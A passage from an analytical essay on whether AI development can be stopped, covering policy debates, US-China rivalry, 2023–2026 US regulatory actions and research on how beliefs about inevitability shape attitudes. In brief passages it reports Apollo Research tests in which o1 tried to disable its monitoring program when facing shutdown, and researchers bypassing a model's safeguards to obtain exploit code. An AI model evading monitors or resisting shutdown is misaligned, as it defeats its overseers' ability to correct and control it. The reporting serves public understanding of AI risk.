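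Drago objects that nobody could disprove this narrower claim. By its logic, if people adopt a technology, its advantage must have been overwhelming, and if they don't, it must have been small. His objection is fair against the essay, which gives no way to measure an advantage beforehand. A better version of the claim would rate each technology's advantage first and then check whether people adopted it.

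The narrower claim also leaves governments much to decide. Many of the AI uses that legislators debate give no country a decisive advantage over another. A country that bans employers from using software marketed as able to read emotions, or companies from offering romantic chatbots to children, will not lose a war or fall behind in growth as a result. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, governments can control these uses as well as they control most other things.

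Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying a technology "may be possible", but they don't count a delay as a success. Whether it is one depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a technology would carry a 20% risk of disaster if it arrived today, and each year of preparation would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. A five-year delay would cut the risk to about 12%, and a ten-year delay to about 7%. A government would have to weigh that reduction against the benefits people lost in the meantime. At the end of their essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that automation should come sooner because it will bring cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. That is a serious reason not to delay, but it matters only if delay is possible.

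Drago thinks their job advertisement also contradicts them. If full automation is inevitable, he says, nobody needs to work for it, just as Marx had no need to write a pamphlet urging on a revolution he thought history guaranteed. This is less convincing, because a person can be certain that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner, or want to be paid to work on it.

### The step to full automation

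In the last part of the argument, Barnett and colleagues claim that companies will replace people rather than just give them better tools. In their example, a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think this applies to virtually every job, and that any country that refuses to replace workers will quickly fall behind.

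Suppose robots do 95% of the cleaning and people do the rest. Each person can look after twenty times as many rooms, but the number of rooms still depends on the number of people. Automating the last 5% removes that limit but saves the owner only 5% of the original wage bill. A law that kept a person involved would therefore cost little, and a foreign rival without such a law would gain little. Full automation has an overwhelming advantage over nearly full automation only where people are too scarce or too slow, as they may be in air combat or some scientific research.

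Drago hopes that AI tools that help people can stay competitive with AI that replaces them, and he compares these tools to renewable energy. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and solar is now among the cheapest sources of electricity. Drago says renewables supply close to half of the world's electricity, but the share is about a third. They are still a strong example of people changing the order in which technologies become practical. But the world also burned more coal in 2024 than in any previous year. Subsidies made solar competitive without removing coal, so the workers Drago wants to protect may need limits on AI that replaces them as well as support for AI that helps them.

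He also argues that AI came early because of choices people made. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and wealthy donors promised a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a charity with nothing to sell. Barnett and colleagues could reply that someone else would have done these things later. They may be right, but people's choices would still have affected when AI arrived, even if its invention was inevitable.

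In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, Barnett himself put the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within a century. Mechanize answers that people will live on investments, charity and government payments, since rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. The company therefore believes that governments cannot prevent automation but will be able to tax the people who own it, who by then would be far richer and no longer need workers.

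### A technology that is normal but hard to contain

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of determinism. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little from them for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new software slowly, often because of regulation. One widely sold program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

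If they are right, governments have time to regulate AI's use as it spreads. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That figure is out of date, because people use AI far more now and the systems are much better. But in 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is much more dangerous than they do, agreed that its effects on employment had so far been slow. Their argument is weaker if AI systems can themselves do the slow work of redesigning a business, since electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them.

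Narayanan and Kapoor oppose determinism, but they too argue that some restrictions on AI cannot be enforced. They say that governments cannot keep powerful AI in a few hands, because many organisations have published their methods and training keeps getting cheaper. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that restrictions can gain a few months at most before dangerous abilities "inevitably become widely available". They would rather put the effort into defences, such as helping hospitals find flaws in their software and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

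People who argue that AI cannot be stopped say that it has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. This is true of running a small model but less true of training the largest ones, which takes huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Falling costs would still make controls on those chips less effective over time. Suppose the most capable model costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. A rival would need $111 million after two years and only about $4 million after five. A government that controlled the chips could therefore hold back groups with $100 million to spend for a little over two years, which might be long enough to repair a good deal of software.

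### The race with China

In Washington, the argument about rivalry is usually that if the United States slows down, China will build the most powerful AI first. Whether this is true depends on what China can do and what its government wants.

There is good evidence that China can compete. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that a rival state could match the leading systems within months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The American export controls, which began in October 2022, therefore seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

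The aims of China's leaders are harder to judge. In 2017 the government announced that China should lead the world in AI by 2030. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes China's AI policy as a branch of state economic planning that treats AI as a tool for modernisation and social stability. In August 2025 the government set targets for spreading AI through most of the economy by 2027. A country could carry out these plans to use AI widely without racing to build a superintelligence. But DeepSeek says openly that it is trying to build artificial general intelligence, and the government has not told it to stop.

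The American government talks about a race more openly. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI, and in July his administration published a plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A country gives up little by making such a proposal, especially when it is behind, as China is.

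Governments' actions are better evidence of what they believe about the AI race than their speeches are. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. He would hardly have agreed to this if he were sure that the winner of the race would dominate the loser. In June 2026, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let officials examine the best American models for up to 30 days before their release. Someone who believed that every week counted would not want this either.

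Narayanan and Kapoor see no strong reason for countries to neglect safety to get ahead in AI. They argue that if a badly tested AI system fails in a hospital or a power station, most of the harm falls on the country that allowed it. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison is sensible for such accidents, but it doesn't cover military AI, which they deliberately exclude, or a system that could do damage across borders.

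Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It could make each country suspicious of the other's ordinary research and make cooperation look naive, until each side cut corners on safety because it expected the other to. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

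### People who fear AI

People who want to slow AI down also claim that it is beyond control. Vinge expected the era after the singularity to be "pretty bad" but thought nobody could prevent it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Werner Heisenberg had made much the same excuse for Otto Hahn's discovery of fission.

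Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for such ideas in three manifestos. One was by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote another, arguing for building technology as fast as possible. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms poor and marginalised people today. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions about each text, including what future its writers hoped for and how much power they thought people had to change course.

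Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI describes catastrophe as almost certain without an international halt to AI development. Andreessen treats free markets and new technology as the only way to achieve prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such stories narrow the choices governments consider, though they say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers.

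The study is useful, but it uses the word "determinism" too broadly. MIRI and DAIR both say what will happen unless people act, and then ask them to act. This is no more fatalistic than a doctor telling a patient that he will die without an operation. MIRI's claim is closer to the warning in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 that control was still possible but soon would not be. Such warnings carry their own risk, because a government that misses the deadline may conclude that there is nothing left to do. The study also covers only three texts, which are too few to show what whole movements believe.

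### Unstoppable development and uncontrollable systems

Barnett and colleagues claim that nobody can stop people from developing AI. MIRI's argument is about a different kind of control: it claims that a sufficiently powerful AI system, once built, could escape its operators. A person can believe either claim without believing the other.

| | Operators could keep control of AI systems | A powerful system could escape its operators |
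|---|---|---|
| **People could stop AI's development or spread** | DAIR | MIRI |
| **Nobody could stop it** | Bill Dally of Nvidia; Narayanan and Kapoor (on its spread) | Vinge |

The two claims also require different evidence. The history of looms, bombs and encryption helps show whether governments can stop people from building something, but not whether a machine will do as its operators intend. Researchers have to test AI systems to learn that. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British testing group, reported on experiments in which it gave OpenAI's model o1 a goal and let it find out that its operators planned to shut it down. In about 5% of those tests, the model tried to switch off a program that was monitoring it. The result is a reason to worry about such systems, though the researchers had arranged the situation to provoke that behaviour. It is not evidence about whether a government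 could have prevented OpenAI from training the model. Similarly, a smuggled shipment of chips is evidence that export controls can be evaded, but not that models trained on those chips will disobey anyone.

Speakers who treat the two claims as one can end up with a policy that neither supports. *The Manhattan Trap* argued that the rivalry claim loses most of its force if a superintelligent system would escape whoever built it. A government that wants to race has to believe that its own system would stay under control.

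Vinge did link the two claims. He thought it would be impractical to confine a superhuman machine, and imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. The prisoner would have almost two years to plan for every minute that passed for the guards. The engineer Eric Drexler believed that people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. Vinge also considered building strict rules into the machine's mind, but expected the rules to make it less capable, so competitors would prefer a more dangerous version without them.

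That last step depends on how much ability a developer has to give up for safety. Researchers can measure this at least partly by comparing the same model with and without its restrictions. If a safe system did 98% as well as an unsafe one, few governments would risk losing control of their AI to gain the other 2%. If it did only half as well, more governments would be tempted to take that risk, and a treaty would need inspectors to catch them.

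## What governments and companies did about AI while calling it unstoppable

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. The letter described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, but its signatories thought governments could stop the race and wanted them to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

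No leading company agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that it was not yet training GPT-5. But in May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. No government tried to impose a moratorium, so the letter's failure is poor evidence about whether one would have worked.

### Six Senate hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal held six hearings on AI oversight. At one of them, Bill Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable,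 and that American companies building it serve the nation's values.

Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her totals are inconsistent. She says in one place that there were 21 witnesses and in another that industry supplied ten of sixteen. Of the 21 people listed in her appendix, eight have only an industry label, three combine industry with academic or research work, and two are former employees. Industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on which of these groups one counts as industry. The wider counts include people who wanted to slow the industry down, such as Bengio. David Evan Harris, whom she lists under academia and civil society, had also worked at Meta.

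Two senators said nobody could stop AI. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". At the second, in July, Blumenthal said of the pause that experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush.

Leach's examples do not establish her argument that the senators took this idea from the industry. Dally made the clearest industry statement she quotes, but not until September, after both senators had spoken. Her earlier example is Altman's testimony in May, and she concedes that he did not explicitly call AI inevitable. The senators may have heard the claim from companies in private, or read it in a newspaper. Leach also does not count how often anyone made the claim.

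She makes a better point when she notes that companies described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules might stall it. A company can avoid this contradiction by saying, roughly as Dally told the senators, that AI will come anyway and only America's lead is fragile, but then it is making a claim about rivalry rather than inevitability.

### The senator who rejected a pause and proposed licences

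In September 2023, about six weeks after he dismissed a pause, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Companies developing advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To get one, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report accidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by AI could sue. These proposals are hard to reconcile with Leach's conclusion that belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider laws that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

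An agency that can refuse a licence can hold back a model for longer than six months. Blumenthal had complained that the gold rush had no rules and few people to enforce any, which is a reason to pass laws. He seems to have meant that companies would not stop voluntarily and Congress would not make them, and he was right on both points.

Leach's conclusion holds in a narrower form. The two senators discussed the conditions under which companies could build more powerful systems, but hardly discussed whether anyone should. Not everyone in the industry opposed licensing. At the first hearing, Altman had asked for a licensing agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself.

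Congress did not enact the framework. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would have barred companies from releasing the most advanced systems until they had taken part in a government testing programme, but it did not pass either.

The White House at first relied on voluntary promises from companies. On the day of Dally's testimony, Nvidia and seven other companies agreed to internal and external testing of their systems before release, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Another seven had made similar promises in July. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January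 2025.

### The attempt to block state laws

With little federal AI law, states began to write their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters argued that companies facing fifty sets of rules would fall behind China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

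That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after a compromise failed. Even so, the rivalry claim had failed to persuade a Republican Senate to override the states. Some states had laws protecting children or musicians that their senators wanted to keep. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. Trump then signed an order creating a team of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money.

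Like the companies that hoped to prevent a privacy law in 1999, people who wanted to block the state laws presumably expected those laws to work. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Republican governors in Florida and Utah were still pursuing state rules in September 2026, nine months after the December 2025 order, though Trump was calling warnings from AI researchers a "HOAX".

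### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving selected partners a model called Claude Mythos, unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model alarmed officials, and by May the White House had drafted an order that would let the government examine such models early. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

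He signed a similar order twelve days later, without a ceremony. The main difference was how long the government could have a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days and the final version up to 30, and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The rivalry claim seems to have changed the decision, though only in degree. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from Trump's worry about China and how much from companies that disliked waiting.

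The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following arrangement:

1. Officials test models' hacking abilities in secret and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether its new model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
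4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes them as running up to that release. The article also likens the arrangement to Biden's, but Biden required reports, whereas Trump invited companies to hand over the models themselves.

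The arrangement is entirely voluntary, and Trump's order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section and does not limit officials' existing powers under other laws. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the arrangement left a great deal to officials' discretion and avoided the ordinary process for making rules.

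### How the government withdrew two models

Officials used one of those powers ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the government used export-control law to forbid the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern.

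Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everybody. CompuServe similarly blocked discussion groups for all its users in 1995 because it could not block them in Germany alone. Nationality is even harder to check than location, since a website's operator sees no difference between a French engineer in Seattle and any other customer there.

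The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Users got Fable back the next day, after 19 days without it.

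A hosted model runs on its owner's computers and answers requests sent over the internet, so its owner is a chokepoint, although Dally had told senators that nobody held one through which AI had to pass. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access because of a single letter.

The government may not have used this power well. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order eliminated no dangerous ability, because other models that remained available had it too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, although it says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a clear and fair procedure. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a similar call for "a more stable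 equilibrium" between companies and regulators.

That same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The comparison fit Congress, which had been discussing AI laws for three years, but not the Commerce Department, which could act within days because it did not have to explain its actions.

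The episode also put pressure on companies to accept "voluntary" limits. Officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since a competitor had just lost its best product for 19 days. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework companies were supposed to follow. The government had disclaimed licensing in June, but it now had something close to what Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in 2023, without the independent body or the published conditions.

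### Models that nobody can recall

The government could not have done this to a downloadable model. Such a model is a file of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without an account and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Once developers publish the weights, they lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Suppose 10,000 people download a model before a government objects, and 99% of them delete it. A hundred copies remain, and any one of them can be copied another 10,000 times.

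Anthropic could also fix Fable for every user at once by adding a filter. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. One of the models that reproduced the disputed code was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had made earlier Kimi models free to download. The American government can't use an export order to control a file already on a computer in Singapore.

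The claim that it is too late to stop a model is therefore true once its developer has published the weights. Before then, a government can stop a downloadable model as easily as a hosted one, provided the developer is within its reach. In the United States, doing so would raise legal difficulties. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating downloadable models.

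Governments can still exert some control after a large model is published, because running it takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes of memory. Six high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each can't hold that much, so most people who want to use the model will rent computers from a cloud company. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. A law that required cloud companies to check their largest customers would miss determined users with their own machines, but would reach most businesses. It would not reach people who run smaller models on their laptops.

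The difference between the two kinds of model also depends on keeping the hosted model's weights secure. If someone steals and publishes them, nobody can recall that model either.

### Companies ask to be slowed down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Many of them presumably owned shares that would lose value in a slowdown, which makes the letter more persuasive than a similar appeal from outsiders.

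Dario Amodei took up the phrase in a September essay, and executives at OpenAI and other companies also called for a slower pace. Trump responded by inviting the companies to the White House. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page accord that promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, more accurately calls it voluntary. Nvidia had now signed promises to two presidents in three years, and no court could enforce either one. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting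 responsibility".

Amodei went further at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- testing by the government or by organisations that it licenses
- outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one
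- a government power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable.

Amodei also wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause, but only the first, a claim about rivalry, bears on whether a pause is feasible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop. Amodei had been a witness in July 2023 when Blumenthal dismissed a pause, and he now held much the same position as Blumenthal, that nobody could stop AI but the government should have the power to block it.

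Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The assertion matters because Anthropic has long used it to justify its existence. The company's explanation, quoted by Lawfare, is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. That reasoning holds only if AI is hard to stop but fairly easy to steer.

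### What the training delay achieved

Anthropic also acted on its own. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on more capable AI.

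The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a mathematical model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
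| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying training by six weeks gains little time because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its staff will have better methods, so the model they train then should be better than the one they would have trained in November. A waiting period achieves more because it applies to every model and prevents the newest one from being used in the research that produces its successor.

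Lifland thinks the estimate for the training run is slightly too low, and warns that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also wants a much bigger slowdown, so it has no reason to exaggerate the benefit of a small one. But the estimate leaves out any effect on other companies, which Amodei partly meant to influence. Citing his experience of recruitment, he argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers push its competitors to follow. It is too early to know whether any competitor will postpone a training run.

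Lifland rejects Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and proposes testing it. The United States would pause its AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Like inspections in the two-state game, this plan would reduce the loss from showing restraint alone, but it works only if American officials can see what Chinese laboratories are doing and restart research before the United States loses its lead. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last. He therefore sees China's ability to compete, which Amodei cites against a pause, as a reason for a treaty.

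Sacks objected to Amodei's proposals for a different reason. Axios reported in December that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. He did not claim that the rules could not work. Audits could protect large companies in this way. If they cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion, and half the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. But the waiting period would mostly restrict whichever company had the strongest model, giving the others time to catch up. The charge is therefore more plausible against the audits than against the rules meant to slow AI down.

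### Who is in charge?

Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, argued in a September 2026 essay, *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, that companies, government and markets each point to another as the one in charge. Events that month fit his description. Trump asked the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed the accord, then asked for laws. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A week later Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, found little interest in regulation at the White House.

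Rhodes's description fits the events of June much less well. For 19 days the government was in charge of Fable, and both Anthropic and the Commerce Department must have known it. The government had control when it wanted it, and by September it preferred to leave the decisions to companies.

Other governments were talking more about control by then. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and accident reporting.

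China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay does not set policy, and Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones, but it weakens the argument that Chinese leaders would never consider restraint because they do not see the danger. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline through which the two countries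 would report AI accidents to each other.

In October, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology that developers have already made public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. In June, American officials had done nearly the reverse by cutting off foreigners' access to models that ran on an American company's computers.

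Britain has no leading AI developer, so it could not withdraw a model as the Commerce Department did, though it could ban one from operating there. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

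## Whether believing a technology is unstoppable makes it so

Senator Blumenthal may have made a pause in AI development slightly less likely by saying it was not going to happen, since anyone who believed him had less reason to ask for one. Merton's example of a bank run shows that a belief can help make itself true. To find out whether a particular belief does, and how strongly, researchers have to change what people believe and observe what they do next. Psychologists have tried this with beliefs about elections, tuition fees and traffic laws, but hardly ever with beliefs about a technology.

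### Liking what seems bound to happen

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California in the week before the 2000 presidential election. Each questionnaire began with a forecast from an invented panel of experts. Some people read that Al Gore would win by 51% to 43%, some read that George W. Bush would win by the same margin, and the rest read a forecast in between. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's victory would be.

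Republicans and Democrats liked a candidate better when they had read that he was likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party, though Democrats rated Bush only slightly higher. People who supported neither party did not change their ratings. Judging from the published statistics, party loyalty accounted for ten to sixteen times as much of the variation in ratings as the forecast did.

Kay and colleagues then told 203 Stanford students that a large or small change in tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of happening. Students minded a large increase less when it seemed more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it seemed unlikely. The likelihood of a small change did not affect their ratings. This pattern explained about 6% of the variation in ratings that other factors had left unexplained, a modest effect.

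By this reasoning, someone who dreads AI might see more good in it after hearing that nobody can stop it. But the students still disliked paying more, and a person who dislikes something slightly less may still oppose it.

A law that takes away a freedom can provoke the opposite reaction. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (*Reactance Versus Rationalization*, 2012) told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

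Students who thought the law was certain liked it better than those who had read only the experts' view (a standardised effect of 0.26), and students who thought it might still fail liked it less (−0.18). Both effects came from students who drove often. Each group had only about 25 students, and chance alone would produce results like these about one time in twenty.

A second experiment gave clearer results. It tested how 258 American adults reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, while those who read that the ban had even a small chance of failing said that phone use mattered more. People who read about a ban in India hardly reacted.

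These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which an 80% chance of a fee increase softened students' attitudes. Perhaps people do not experience a fee increase as a loss of freedom. The tuition study also compared likely changes with unlikely ones and had no control group that heard nothing about an increase, so even the students who faced a likely increase may have been more hostile than if nobody had mentioned it. If the 2012 results are right, telling people that AI is almost certain to arrive could strengthen their opposition, and only a claim they accepted as completely certain would make them give in.

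Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the 2012 experiments. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) qualified their results, finding that people accepted a restrictive policy when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it. This suggests that citizens who closely follow an argument about AI are the least likely to be talked into accepting the technology.

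Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory by comparing attitudes just before and after three expected changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days after it than in the days before. A bottle ban can't improve anybody's life within a few days, so experience probably doesn't explain the shift. The shift also means that merely expecting a change has a weaker effect than its arrival. The effect varies by subject. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

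The nearest thing to an independent check is Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck's study of the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. In an experiment, people who read that the court would probably approve such marriages became more favourable to them. But when Tankard and Paluck followed 1,063 people through the real decision, they came to think that other Americans were more supportive, while their own opinions stayed the same.

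Most of this research on restrictions is about laws, so its findings favor a government that acts firmly at least as much as a company that calls its product inevitable. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose from about a third just before it began in 2006 to around 70% five years later, although drivers had by then also noticed the lighter traffic. Australia's age limit for social media is in a weaker position because the High Court is considering whether to strike it down. The 2012 experiments suggest that opponents of the limit will dislike it more while the case is undecided.

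### Managers who said there was no choice

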